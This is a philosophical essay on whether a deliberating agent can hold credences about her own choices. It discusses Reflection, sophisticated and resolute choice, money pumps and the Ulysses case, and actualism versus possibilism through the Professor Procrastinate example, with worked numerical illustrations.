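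Liu and Price discuss a simpler version, in which an agent has credences about what someone will do and then discovers that she is that person. They compare her to Miss Marple, who is still working out what her lunchtime evidence means when she realizes that the butler is a man she once saw trying on a bowler in a hat shop. She had hardly suspected the man in the shop, but now her opinion of him is as unsettled as her opinion of the butler. The comparison makes it less surprising that learning who someone is can suspend a credence. It doesn't help with the case in which the person never learns which of the two she is, and Hájek's objection to the thesis is strongest in that case.

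### The credence that vanishes and returns

The restriction leads to a problem about time even when no other choice is involved. On the bus, the diner's credence is 0.6 for pizza tonight and 0.62 for pizza next week. At seven o'clock she starts to deliberate and, on the strong thesis, loses both credences. At a quarter past she orders pizza, and her credences become 1 for tonight and 0.9 for next week.

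Rabinowicz and Hájek both question the loss of her credence at seven o'clock, when she has only opened a menu. Hájek also objects that neither change in her credence follows conditionalization, the standard rule for learning from evidence.

The return is easier to defend than the loss. When she orders the pizza, she learns that she is having pizza tonight. If conditional credences don't depend on unconditional ones, as Hájek himself believes, she already had a credence of 0.9 in pizza next week given pizza tonight, and she can adopt that figure once she has ordered.

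On the milder version of the thesis that Rabinowicz describes, the part of the diner's mind that forms beliefs keeps the 0.6 credence, but the part that makes choices can't use it. The credence never disappears, so conditionalization has no disappearance to explain. But on the strong thesis she has no such credence, and Rabinowicz asks why she should have to exclude the number if it does no harm. Vavova's version also avoids the problem, since it doesn't require the credence to disappear and return.

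Hájek's other objection concerns Reflection, the principle that a person's credence today should equal the average of the credences he expects to have later. Suppose that at noon someone has a credence of ½ that he will order red wine tonight, and knows that he will be deliberating about it at seven. The thesis implies that he will have no such credence at seven, so there is nothing to average. Reflection then seems to require that he have no credence at noon either, although the thesis allows him one.

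Liu and Price reply that the same argument would apply to Miss Marple. If she knows in the morning that she will find new evidence at lunch and spend the afternoon thinking about it, she expects to have no settled credence about the butler at three o'clock. On a literal reading of Reflection, she should therefore give up her 75 per cent credence before lunch. They conclude that the literal reading is wrong. They also report a referee's suggestion that Reflection may apply only to credences a person actually has. The referee noted that Hájek's argument would then fail as well.

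That suggestion seems right, and the diner's figures show how it would work. On the bus, she thinks there is a 0.6 chance that she will have pizza tonight and a 0.4 chance that she will have Chinese. Once she has ordered, her credence in pizza next week will be 0.9 or 0.2. The average is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62,

which is her credence on the bus. Reflection therefore holds between the bus and the order, and only the fifteen minutes in between are missing. Leaving them out is reasonable, because the point of Reflection is to take account of what one will know later, and a person who has no opinion at seven gives her earlier self nothing to take account of. Even someone who thinks that Marple has a rough credence all afternoon can accept this. The thesis can therefore survive the objection from Reflection.

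The Marple example does less to answer the objection from conditionalization, because Marple has learned something new and the diner hasn't. For the diner, Liu and Price have to rely on transparency. Anyone who doubts that transparency extends that far still has no explanation of what happens to the diner's credence of 0.6 at seven o'clock.

Liu and Price also use Marple to defend the spread of gaps. Suppose she thinks that the butler is likely to strike again if he is guilty. Then, while she paces the garden, her credence that he will strike again is suspended along with her credence that he is guilty. They regard this as a normal part of revising one's beliefs. It is easiest to accept when the revision is short, such as an afternoon or the quarter of an hour a diner needs to order.

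### Deliberation that lasts for months

Some decisions take much longer, such as the choice between two university jobs in Hájek's example, where one dean raises the salary partway through. Suppose the offers come in March, one from the north of the country and one from the south, and the candidate has to answer by the end of May. If she has no credence about her choice throughout that time, she has none about most of next year. She can't say how likely it is that her children will change schools, or that she will need a snow shovel. Most people in her position could tell their landlord in April whether they expected to stay in their flat, but if the thesis is true, she can't say "probably not".

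In February, when she was only hoping for offers, the choice of a job was a later choice and she could forecast it. A defender of the thesis has to say when it becomes a present choice. If that happens as soon as she begins to weigh the jobs, the gap lasts from then until she answers. On Schick's view, a person can already deliberate about a choice she expects to face, so the gap would start even earlier, though he was defending only the ban on certainty.

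Alternatively, the choice could be present only while she is thinking about it. Her credence would then vanish whenever she thought about the jobs and return whenever she went to cook dinner. Howard Sobel made fun of this idea in a comment that Rabinowicz prints. If someone interrupts us while we are deliberating and asks what we will do, we find that we already have an opinion. Sobel thought nobody would claim that the question had suddenly produced this opinion, except to keep an argument going.

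A better answer is that a choice becomes present when the person sets out to settle it. In April, the candidate could accept one of the jobs at once, or she could wait until she has visited both campuses. If she has already decided to wait, she is no longer choosing whether to answer now, and her decision in May is a later choice. She can forecast it even though she spends her evenings going over the arguments, and the thesis would apply only when she sits down to reply. This answer fits most defenders' emphasis on the time of decision. It also lets them agree with Hájek about the salary, since the dean's offer can raise her credence in taking that job from, say, 0.5 to 0.6.

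Restricting the thesis in this way leaves out most of what people ordinarily call deliberation. The candidate also doesn't always know when she is settling the matter. She may go through the offers one evening in April, meaning only to get her thoughts in order, and find by bedtime that she has decided. If the choice was a present one that evening, she wasn't entitled to a credence about it, but she had no way of knowing this at the time. Hájek makes a similar complaint about the person who doesn't know which of two people she is. If the choice became present only at the moment she made up her mind, the thesis would apply only to that moment and not to the deliberation before it.

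In practice, she could forecast at some times and deliberate at others. She might tell her landlord at noon that she will probably leave, and go back to comparing the jobs after supper. Liu and Price consider practical reasons why it is odd to predict one's toast while ordering it. Those reasons have little force here, because she doesn't have to do both at once, her leanings may stay the same for weeks, and a forecast is worth having while the decision is still a long way off. The milder version of the thesis that Rabinowicz describes allows her to alternate like this.

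Hieronymi thinks the deliberator doesn't need to alternate between predicting and deciding. In one of her examples, a person is deciding whether to adopt a child. Her best friend is confident that she will, and she trusts her friend and believes it too. But the decision is momentous, and she doesn't yet see the reasons for adopting as her friend expects her to. Hieronymi thinks the person can keep her prediction while she decides, and that the opposing view, on which she must put it aside, is backwards. As the person slowly comes to see why she should adopt, she has more and more reason to think that her friend knows her well.

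The friend's testimony matters because it lets the person predict her decision without making it. If she had predicted the adoption by considering the reasons for it herself, a defender of the thesis could say that she had already decided. Because she relies on her friend instead, she is confident of what she will decide before she has worked through the reasons. Hájek similarly argues that if an agent regards someone as an expert on what she will do, she ought to take that person's probability as her own, which the thesis forbids while she deliberates.

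The example is less straightforward if the candidate's own reasoning starts to favor the other job. Suppose a close friend is sure that she will go north, but the candidate finds the southern job better every time she compares the two. She can trust her friend less, or she can expect her own preference to pass. Hieronymi allows the second response in a more fanciful example, in which someone pays neuroscientists to make sure that she decides to go for a walk at 7:30 every morning. One cold morning she decides to stay on the sofa, but she remains confident that she will change her mind by 7:30.

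The candidate can sensibly think this way in April, when she may know that she always prefers whichever campus she visited last and that she hasn't been back to the northern one yet. Thinking this way is much harder in May, with the southern contract in front of her. If she still expects her preference to pass, she has a reason not to sign yet, and if she signs, her friend was wrong.

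## Ulysses and predicting a later choice in order to make an earlier one

The job candidate who expects her preference to pass has a reason not to sign today, so a forecast of her later choice helps her make an earlier one. Ulysses uses a forecast in the same way in the *Odyssey*. He wants to hear the Sirens, whose song makes sailors steer for the rocks, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to tighten the ropes if he begs them to let him go.

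A decision tree shows such a problem in the order in which the choices arise. In the harbour, Ulysses chooses between being tied to the mast and sailing free. If he chooses the mast, he has no more decisions to make and will hear the song in some discomfort, which is worth, say, 8 to him. If he sails free, he will face another choice when the song begins. He can hold his course, which is worth 10, or steer for the rocks, which is worth −100. He assigns these values while still in the harbour, and he may value the outcomes differently once he hears the song.

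Let *q* be his credence in the harbour that he would steer for the rocks if he sailed free. Sailing free is then worth

(1 − *q*) × 10 + *q* × (−100) = 10 − 110*q*.

The mast is better if sailing free is worth less than 8, which happens when *q* is above 2/110, or about 0.018. Sailing free is worth 8.9 if *q* is 0.01, so he doesn't need the ropes, but it is worth only 4.5 if *q* is 0.05, so he does. He couldn't make this comparison if he had no credence about what he would do when he heard the song.

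The strong thesis allows him this credence, because *q* is conditional on his sailing free, and the calculation doesn't need an unconditional one.

The same need for self-prediction arises in games. Rabinowicz describes one in which the first player can stop at once, and both players then get 9. If he continues, the second player can stop, which gives both of them 0, or hand the move back. The first player can then stop, again for 0 each, or continue, for 10 each. The expected value of continuing at the first move is 10 multiplied by the probability that each player will continue later, so the first player's confidence in himself and his confidence in the other player matter equally. If he puts both probabilities at 94 per cent, continuing is worth 0.94 × 0.94 × 10, or about 8.8, so he should take the 9. If he puts both at 95 per cent, continuing is worth slightly more than 9.

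Rabinowicz uses this game against Schick, who applied the weak thesis to options that a person only expects to face. Theorists usually solve such games by backward induction, working out the last choice first and treating it as settled when considering the one before. Rabinowicz objects that this would sometimes be impossible if players couldn't predict their own later moves. However, Schick rules out only certainty, and a player who is 99 per cent sure of his later move can still do the calculation. Extending the strong thesis to later choices would cause a much bigger problem, because neither this player nor Ulysses would have a probability to assign to his later choice.

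### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Economists came to this problem through the study of saving. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether a person who makes the best plan for spending his money will follow it if everything turns out as he expected. In general he won't, because people often give a pleasure more weight as it gets closer.

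Strotz mentions the pleasure of drinking champagne on his birthday. A plan to wait for that pleasure can fail, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the birthday is on a Sunday, and opening the bottle is worth 10 then but 6 on Saturday. The drinker gives full weight to a pleasure today, half weight to one tomorrow and a third to one the day after. On Friday, Saturday's champagne is worth 3 to him and Sunday's 3.33, so he plans to wait. On Saturday, the values are 6 and 5, so he opens the bottle. If his weights fell by the same proportion each day, say to 0.7 and then 0.49, he would prefer to wait on both Friday and Saturday. Strotz proves that in his model a person will confirm his earlier plans only if he discounts the future at a constant rate.

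A naive chooser picks the plan that looks best now and assumes he will follow it, but he picks again at the next opportunity. Strotz calls a consumer who fails to notice his own inconsistency a "spendthrift". A naive Ulysses ignores *q*, sails free because holding his course is worth 10, and steers for the rocks if the song changes his mind.

A sophisticated chooser predicts what he will do later and plans around it. Strotz describes two ways of doing this. The drinker can precommit, either by giving up the option or by arranging a penalty. If he has to pay a friend a forfeit worth 2 for opening the bottle on Saturday, Saturday's champagne will be worth only 4 when the day comes, so he will wait and never pay. If he can't precommit, he can choose the best plan that he would actually follow. Strotz thinks that being in an "intertemporal tussle" with oneself is not obviously irrational, but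 that it is irrational not to take it into account.

Peter Hammond compared these policies in *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice* (1976), using the example of a potential addict. The person would most like to take a drug for a while and then stop, and least like to become addicted. But once he has started, he will prefer to go on. A naive person starts and becomes addicted, while a sophisticated one sees that stopping later isn't realistic and never starts.

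Strotz left risk out of his model, so the drinker can work out exactly what he will do on Saturday. Ulysses has only a credence about his later choice, but he reasons similarly. A decision tree can contain choice nodes, where the person decides, and chance nodes, where something outside his control settles what happens. When a sophisticated Ulysses calculates 10 − 110*q*, he treats his later choice node as if it were a chance node.

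Edward McClennen defends a third policy, resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). According to Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), a resolute chooser considers every outcome he could reach through the tree, picks one of the best and follows the path to it. Ulysses would sail free, hold his course and get 10. McClennen thinks this need not be a struggle, because adopting a plan changes how the person later evaluates his options, so Ulysses will think holding his course is better by the time the song begins.

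Part of McClennen's case is that sophisticated choosers can suffer avoidable losses. Rabinowicz found a striking example in 1997. Suppose a woman has three paintings to compare, and she prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. Such circles can arise when she judges each pair on several different qualities. A trader will make her three offers, whatever she answers. Each time, for a small fee, she can exchange the painting she has for the one she prefers to it. She starts with A and reasons backwards:

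- She will accept the last offer, whichever painting she then has.
- When she gets the middle offer, accepting will therefore take her one painting further round the circle than refusing, and she will prefer that.
- If she refuses the opening offer, she will end up with C after paying two fees. If she accepts it, she will end up with A after paying three. She prefers A to C, so she accepts.

She ends up with the painting she started with and has paid three fees. All her forecasts were correct. A resolute chooser with the same preferences could plan to exchange twice, keep C and refuse the last offer.

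### Levi on trees and plans

A plan, or strategy, specifies what a person will do at every choice node she might reach. Ulysses has three plans: choose the mast, sail free and hold his course, or sail free and steer for the rocks. Decision theorists often assume that his tree, the "extensive form" of the problem, is equivalent to a "normal form" in which he makes a single choice among the three plans. In the normal form, he compares only the plans' values of 8, 10 and −100, so he would choose to sail free and hold his course, and *q* would be irrelevant.

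In *Consequentialism and Sequential Choice* (first published in 1991), Levi rejects the equivalence. He describes a decision tree in which a person first chooses between A and B. After A she chooses between 1 and 2, and after B between 3 and 4. Levi holds that only A and B are options for her at the start. She can predict whether she would choose 1 after A, but she can't yet choose "A and then 1", because she will make the later choice when she gets there.

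Levi's requirement that a person be certain of carrying out whatever option she chooses leads to the same conclusion. "Sail free and hold course" isn't an option for Ulysses in the harbour if he thinks he might choose it and still steer for the rocks. His option is to sail free, and he has to judge it partly by what he would do afterwards.

Levi can also use the crowding-out thesis to argue that the tree and the normal form are different problems, because they allow Ulysses different credences. In the tree, he can predict what he will do when he hears the song, since he isn't deciding that yet. In the normal form, he is choosing among the three plans, so he is already deciding it and can't also predict it. Suppose he is certain that he would steer for the rocks. In the tree, this is a good reason to choose the mast. In the normal form, under Levi's weak thesis, he can't be certain of this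 and still count holding his course among his options.

The crowding-out thesis may add little to the point about carrying out plans. Levi meant to examine the assumptions about which plans are feasible, according to a description of one of his earlier research projects reproduced on Grantome. But someone who rejects the thesis can question those assumptions too, as Rabinowicz does. The possibility that Ulysses won't keep to a plan is enough to distinguish adopting the plan from getting its outcome.

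The thesis matters more if Ulysses is certain that he would keep to his plan. He can then choose in the harbour to sail free and hold his course, much as the woman can decide on Monday to go to Friday's concert. By Levi's standard, holding his course becomes part of his present choice, and he should have no credence about whether he will do it. Rabinowicz would still say that Ulysses has another choice to make at sea, because a resolute agent "is not a robot" and can abandon his plan. But if Levi is right, two people facing the same decision tree may differ in which of their later acts they can predict, because one of them can already decide on an act that the other can only predict.

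### Hammond's argument for a complete ordering

Levi wanted to separate trees from plans because of an argument, developed by Hammond in several papers up to 1988, that a rational person must have a complete ordering of her options. For any two options, she must either prefer one or be indifferent. Levi calls this view "ordinalism" and rejects it. He thinks that when a person's values conflict or her evidence leaves the probabilities unclear, she can rationally fail to rank two options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice*, people often treat options as unranked in practice, because measuring very different things on a common scale may be too hard.

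Hammond's main premise, which he calls consequentialism, is that which results are acceptable depends only on the consequences a person can reach, not on the shape of the decision tree. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) states this more exactly. A single rule for choosing from sets of consequences must account for the results of acceptable behaviour in every finite tree, and in what remains of the tree once the person is partway through it.

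The candidate with two job offers can illustrate how this leads to a complete ordering. Suppose she cares about research and family life but can't say how to weigh one against the other. The northern university is offering a raise that expires today. Her scores for the jobs are:

| Job | Research | Family life |
|---|---|---|
| Northern, with the raise | 7 | 5 |
| Northern, without the raise | 6 | 4 |
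| Southern | 4 | 8 |

If she chose among all three at once, the northern job without the raise would be unacceptable, because the same job with the raise is better in both respects. Either of the other two would be acceptable.

Now suppose she must decide today whether to accept the northern job with the raise. If she lets the raise expire, she will choose next month between the southern job and the northern job without the raise. Letting it expire seems acceptable, since she may then take the southern job. But next month it will also be acceptable to take the northern job, because she can't rank the two. She could therefore end up in the northern job without the raise, although she did nothing unacceptable at either stage. The tree allows a result that the single choice excludes, which violates Hammond's premise. He concludes that she should be able to rank the jobs.

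Levi can reply that she doesn't face a single choice among three jobs today. "Let the raise expire and take the southern job" is a plan, not an option. She has to consider what she would choose next month. If her credence that she would take the northern job is *r*, letting the raise expire has an expected research score of

6*r* + 4(1 − *r*) = 4 + 2*r*,

which is always below 7, and an expected family score of

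4*r* + 8(1 − *r*) = 8 − 4*r*,

which is above 5 only if *r* is below 0.75. Levi's rule for such conflicts begins by keeping every option that is best on at least one permissible way of weighing the values. If she gives family life all the weight on one of them, letting the raise expire passes this test when *r* is 0.5 but not when it is 0.9. So the tree can differ from the single choice for a good reason, namely that she can't decide today what she will do next month. Without the equivalence of trees and plans, Hammond's argument doesn't force her to rank the jobs.

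This reply still leaves her in an uncomfortable position. She may find it hard to estimate *r*, because her reasons won't favour either job next month. And if *r* is 0.5, she has an even chance of taking the northern job without a raise she could have had. *Money-Pump Arguments* defends complete orderings by appeal to avoidable losses, and rejects the replies that foresight or resoluteness would prevent the losses. *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* criticizes Hammond's argument but offers a related one about sequences of choices that leave a person worse off.

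Levi also rejects complete orderings because probabilities can be unclear, and this reason faces a similar challenge. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue that, under general conditions, people who avoid bets with unclear odds will give up something they could have kept and get nothing in return. Hammond also changed his argument in 2022, replacing consequentialism with a condition called "prerationality". Levi's point about plans therefore answers only one of the arguments for complete orderings.

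### Rabinowicz's wise choice

In *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too*, Rabinowicz (1995) argues that foresight and resolution are compatible. The two seem to conflict because each comes with an assumption that he rejects. Sophisticated choosers assume "separability", the claim that earlier plans make no difference to what it is rational to do later. Resolute choosers assume that a decision tree reduces to its normal form. Rabinowicz proposes "wise choice", in which a person predicts which plans he would carry out if he adopted them, and adopts the best of those.

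For Ulysses, the relevant credence is now how likely he is to steer for the rocks *given* that he has resolved not to. Rabinowicz's version in 2000 asks only whether the person expects to carry out the plan. That is too coarse here. If Ulysses is 95 per cent sure that he would hold his course, he expects to do so in the ordinary sense, but the remaining 5 per cent is enough to make the mast better. He should put the credence itself into the calculation. Suppose that without a resolution, he would have an even chance of steering for the rocks. A sophisticated chooser who thinks resolutions make no difference will choose the mast. A wise chooser's decision depends on how much a resolution would help:

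| Chance of steering for the rocks after resolving not to | Value of resolving and sailing free | Wise choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −45 | the mast |
| 0.05 | 4.5 | the mast |
| 0.01 | 8.9 | resolve and sail free |

In *Between Sophistication and Resolution* (Rabinowicz 2020), the wise chooser still reasons backwards, but he predicts each later choice from his present preferences, on the supposition that he is in the later situation. Rabinowicz considers whether this is just sophisticated choice with a fuller description of the outcomes. For example, we could treat holding course after a resolution and holding course without one as different outcomes with different values. He thinks such redescriptions are possible but have drawbacks and limits.

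Predictions of this kind also face a difficulty that Rabinowicz later raised about backward induction. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, find it implausible that a person would keep trusting her own rationality after acting irrationally. The woman with the paintings accepts the opening offer partly because of what she thinks she would do if she refused it. But by her own reasoning, refusing would be a mistake, and someone who has made one mistake may make another. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz avoid the problem by using cases in which backward induction always recommends a move that ends the sequence. Ulysses can't avoid it so easily, because if the mast is the better choice, sailing free would already be a mistake, and his estimate of *q* should reflect what that mistake would reveal about his judgement.

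Rabinowicz agrees with McClennen that being resolute is good, but he denies that rationality requires it. Self-control over time is an ability that varies from person to person, weakens over longer periods and improves with training. He thinks the rationality of a decision depends on what the person believes and values when she makes it, not on whether she can control what she does later.

He compares a person at different times to a married couple who own things jointly but make decisions separately. Suppose the wife prefers painting B to A and A to C, while the husband prefers C to B. A trader can charge the wife a fee to swap A for B, the husband a fee to swap B for C, and the wife another fee to swap C for A. The couple lose money although neither of them has circular preferences or chose irrationally. The comparison suits someone whose resolutions have little effect, but it is less apt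 for someone whose resolutions usually work, since a wife can't normally settle her husband's choice by making up her own mind.

### What a forecast leaves out

A resolute chooser can object to the figure *q* itself. The calculation 10 − 110*q* treats *q* like the probability of a storm. But Ulysses can't prevent a storm by deciding against it, whereas steering for the rocks would be his own action. He seems to understate his control over his steering if he treats it as a given fact. If Hieronymi is right that a decision gives a person a view of the future just as a prediction does, Ulysses could be confident that he will hold his course because he has decided to, without first estimating how likely he is to hold it.

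The objection has little force in Homer's story, because the song overpowers the listener's judgement and Ulysses knows it, but it has more force in ordinary cases. For example, someone deciding whether to drive to a party can leave the car at home (8), take it and drink only water (10), or take it and drive home drunk (−100). He has much more control over what he drinks than Ulysses has over the effect of the song, and it would be strange for him to estimate his chance of drinking without also resolving not to.

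Wise choice answers part of this objection, since the driver can base his estimate on what he would do after making a sincere resolution. The resolute chooser may reply that the driver is still treating his own steadfastness as a fact to discover. But a naive chooser who drives to the party also intends to drink only water, and he differs from the resolute chooser only in what he does when someone offers him wine. The driver needs evidence to know beforehand which of them he resembles, and the obvious evidence is his record at other parties. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) likewise allows people to use self-prediction in deliberation, but argues that what a fully rational and strong-willed person ought to do keeps some weight even for those who expect to fall short.

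With these stakes, the driver can trust himself a great deal and still leave the car at home. Taking it makes sense only if his resolution fails less than about one time in fifty-five, so a resolution that fails one time in fifty isn't reliable enough. By leaving the car, he also exercises control, since he uses his present choice to rule out a result he fears. He gives up 2 because he can't fully rely on himself, and if he often goes to parties, he has a reason to become more reliable. Ulysses gives up the same amount by having himself tied to the mast. His forecast doesn't excuse him from any obligation, because he didn't owe it to anyone to remain free to steer.

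## Professor Procrastinate and predictions of one's own failure

People often have to predict that they will let someone else down, and it is harder to know what to do with such a prediction than with one like Ulysses's. The standard example comes from Jackson and Pargetter's *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986). An editor invites a professor to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time, so the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it, though nothing would stop him from writing it. The book will then go without a review, or get one very late, which is worse than if he had declined.

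The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) credits the original version of Professor Procrastinate to Holly Smith, who published it in 1978 under the name Holly Goldman. In a variant of her case, a graduate student wants comments on a paper that she will soon present to employers. She will get a first-rate job offer if the professor comments, a second-rate one if someone else does, and none if the professor agrees to comment but doesn't.

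Suppose that accepting and writing the review is worth 10, declining is worth 5, and accepting without writing is worth 0. Let *w* be the professor's credence that he would write the review if he accepted. Accepting is then worth

10 × *w* + 0 × (1 − *w*) = 10*w*,

which is more than 5 only if *w* is above 0.5. If he has delivered two of the last ten reviews he agreed to write, he might put *w* at 0.2, and accepting would be worth only 2. A sophisticated chooser, who plans around his later choices, would decline at once. However, the professor is able to write the review, and whether he does is up to him. Philosophers disagree about whether he may treat his own expected failure as a reason to turn the editor down.

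### Actualism and possibilism

According to actualism, what a person ought to do now depends partly on what she *would* do later. The professor would not write the review if he accepted, so on this view he ought to decline. According to possibilism, it depends on what she *could* do later. In the simplest version, she ought to do something if it is part of the best course of action open to her over the rest of her life. The professor's best course is to accept and write the review, so on this view he ought to accept.

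Most contributors to this debate assume there is a fact about what the professor would do, and ask what he ought to do given all the facts, including any he doesn't know. His credence matters if we ask instead what he ought to do given his evidence. The same dispute arises for both questions, but one of the actualists' replies works for only one of them.

That reply concerns a complication in Jackson and Pargetter's actualism. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes them as separating how to evaluate an option from which options to compare. Declining is better than accepting when the professor compares just those two, but accepting and writing is best when he compares whole courses of action. They conclude that he ought to decline and also that he ought to accept and write, although he can't do both. This means giving up the principle that someone who ought to do two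 things together ought to do each of them.

Jackson and Pargetter also hold that no ethical theory should make it impossible for a person to do everything she ought. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their argument that their own theory doesn't. They say the professor ought to decline only because he wouldn't write the review if he accepted, so if he did accept and write it, he would have had no obligation to decline.

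This works if the obligation depends on what he would in fact do, but not if it depends on his evidence. Suppose *w* is 0.2 when the editor telephones, and the professor accepts and then writes the review. His success doesn't change the evidence he had during the call, and on that evidence accepting was worth 2 and declining 5. So on the evidence-based view he ought to have declined, even though he did the best thing he could. A professor who has only his record to go on still needs to know which of the two obligations should guide his answer.

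The main objection to actualism is that it lets people escape obligations through their own vices. A conscientious colleague with the same invitation would be obligated to do the work, but the professor isn't, because the professor procrastinates. In a more extreme case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today. He could kill nobody on either day, but actualism implies that he ought to kill someone today. Jackson and Pargetter can add that he also ought to kill nobody over the two days. Earlier actualist theories, including one that Smith published in 1976, don't allow for even this second obligation.

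Possibilism has the opposite problem, because it can require acts that will foreseeably lead to disaster. Suppose the professor will do nothing if he agrees to help the graduate student, and she will then get no job offers and kill herself. Possibilism still implies that he ought to agree, because he could agree and then write the comments. It would imply this no matter how terrible the result or how certain he was of failing.

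Possibilists reply by distinguishing unconditional from conditional obligations. Unconditionally, the professor ought to agree and write the comments. But given that he won't write them, he ought to decline. This makes the theory less alarming, but it also makes his forecast important again, because he has to judge whether he will write the comments to know whether the conditional obligation applies to him.

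Advice raises a similar difficulty. A friend who knows the professor well would tell him that he should decline. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, agrees that she should say this but thinks it would be false. He compares the professor to a contrary child who always does the opposite of what we tell him. If hundreds of lives depend on the child's turning right, we shouldn't tell him to turn right, even though he ought to. The comparison may explain what the friend should say, but it doesn't help the professor advise himself, because he can't reasonably decline on the basis of advice that he believes to be false.

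Actualism is sometimes the stricter theory. Timmerman and Swenson imagine an apathetic man who can spend tonight playing video games or reading Peter Singer, a philosopher who argues that people should give much more to charity. He could give his spare money to charity tomorrow after doing either, and the two courses would be equally good. But he will give the money only if he reads Singer. Possibilism permits him to play, because playing and then giving is one of the best courses open to him. Actualism requires him to read, because he wouldn't give the money after playing.

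### What the professor can secure today

Securitism is an intermediate view based on which later acts a person can secure by what she decides now. Smith moved towards it in 1978, when she proposed that a person is now able to do something later only if she would do it supposing she now wanted to. Doug Portmore's 2011 version is based on what she would do if she now had the right intentions and attitudes that are reasonable for her to have.

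Securitism distinguishes between two professors, neither of whom would write a review after accepting it. The first would accept in bad faith, having already decided not to write it, although he would write it if he decided to. The second would mean to write it but would put it off whatever he intended today. Possibilism implies that both ought to accept, and a simple actualism implies that both ought to decline. Securitism implies that the first ought to accept and write, because only his present intention stands in the way and he can change it, while the second ought to decline.

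Critics correctly object that securitism still excuses the well-meaning professor because of a vice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a core intuition behind securitism is that we should treat the parts of our future that we can't secure as we treat other people's futures, and take them as given when working out what to do now. This is close to Ramsey's idea of dissociating one's future self, except that the professor may dissociate himself only from later acts that no decision he makes today would settle.

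These definitions treat securing an act as all or nothing, whereas the professor's control over his later writing is probably a matter of degree. Suppose his credence that he will write depends on how he accepts:

| How he accepts | Credence that he writes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no plans | 0.1 | 1 |
| Firmly resolves to write | 0.4 | 4 |
| Resolves, and agrees to send the editor a page every Friday | 0.7 | 7 − 1 = 6 |

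The 1 in the last row represents the nuisance of the weekly deadline. Declining is worth 5, which is better than accepting with no plans or with only a resolution, but worse than accepting with the weekly deadline. A professor who refuses because *w* is 0.1 has considered only how likely he is to write if he accepts and does nothing about his procrastination, but he could also accept and do something about it.

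In *Rules, Rights, and Hedges*, Schwenkler and Bierson apply similar reasoning to the graduate student. If she is in the professor's department, his post may oblige him to agree and to immediately arrange whatever will make him follow through. If no arrangement would work, they think he should resign, because he can't do a central part of his job.

### Coping with a fault and taking advantage of it

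Even if the professor's likely failure affects what he ought to do, it may still be wrong for him to reason from it. Louise (2009), in *I won't do it! Self-prediction, moral obligation and moral deliberation*, treats these as separate issues. She argues that predictions of wrongdoing affect a person's objective obligations, and that the person may use them in deliberating if certain conditions hold. She also finds a tension between agency and prediction. In an earlier manuscript, Louise applies actualism and possibilism to someone considering committing herself to a life of sacrifice. Possibilism judges the commitment by the best that could come of it, and actualism by what would actually come of it.

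Stephen White proposes a condition on using such predictions in *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning*. One of his examples is a woman who would like to telephone her mother on Mother's Day. It would be best to call and be kind, but she knows from past calls that she would probably say something cruel, so she sends an email. In another, a friend has told Pierre an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and expects to reveal this one sooner or later, so he reveals it now, when it will make him popular. Both expect to fall short of the best course and settle for the second best. White thinks the woman is coping responsibly with a fault, while Pierre is just giving in to one.

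Berislav Marušić would also object to the woman's reasoning. He holds that if someone uses evidence to settle whether she will do something that is up to her, she treats it as if it were not up to her, and so evades responsibility. White replies that the woman denies only that she can settle the matter *now*. She expects to abandon any resolution once her mother asks about her love life, but she accepts that she would be to blame for whatever she said. Similarly, the professor can tell the editor that he would never finish the review and admit that this would be his own fault.

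White also partly agrees with the securitists. A person's reasons can depend on what she would be willing to do later, but not on what she is willing to do now, because then she could get rid of an obligation simply by not wanting to fulfil it.

However, White thinks that calculating expected values isn't enough, because the calculation could justify Pierre as easily as the woman. He adds what he calls an anti-opportunism constraint, which applies when a person could follow the best course but will probably start on it and end up with the worst. She may choose the second-best course instead only if its advantages over the worst are enough to justify her choice, leaving out any advantage it also has over the best. The woman emails to spare her mother's feelings, which a kind call would do too, so her reason counts. Pierre's reason doesn't count, because it is the popularity he will gain, which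 he would have to forgo if he kept the secret.

To test the constraint on the professor, we need to know why declining is worth 5. Suppose that 3 comes from the review someone else will write and 2 from his free time. If he accepts, he will lose the free time whether or not he finishes the review, because he will spend it reading the book and worrying.

| What he does | Value of the review | Value of his free time | Total |
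|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts and writes | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Declines | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Accepts and doesn't write | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the expected-value calculation, he should decline if *w* is below 0.5. Under White's constraint, he has to ignore his free time, because declining has that advantage over writing the review as well as over failing to write it. Declining is then worth 3 and accepting is worth 10*w*, so he may decline only if *w* is below 0.3.

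At a credence of 0.2, either rule permits him to decline. At 0.4, accepting is worth 4, which is less than the full value of declining but more than the 3 he is allowed to count. White's constraint then requires him to accept, although he will probably fail. White thinks trying can be right even when failure is likely. In one of his examples, a criminal outside a police station ought to go in to confess, although he will probably walk out without saying a word.

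The threshold is lower so that a professor does not benefit from being unreliable. A reliable professor would have to give up his free time to write the review, so an unreliable one may not count the same free time in favour of declining.

Schwenkler and Bierson think that the constraint excludes too much. In one of their examples, a billionaire will make a huge gift to charity if you run a marathon in six months. To register, you would have to miss your child's piano recital, and you doubt that you would do the training. If the best course is to register and finish the race, then under White's constraint the recital has no weight as a reason to decline. Schwenkler and Bierson find this incredible. It is similarly hard to believe that the professor's free time counts for nothing if he would spend it with his children.

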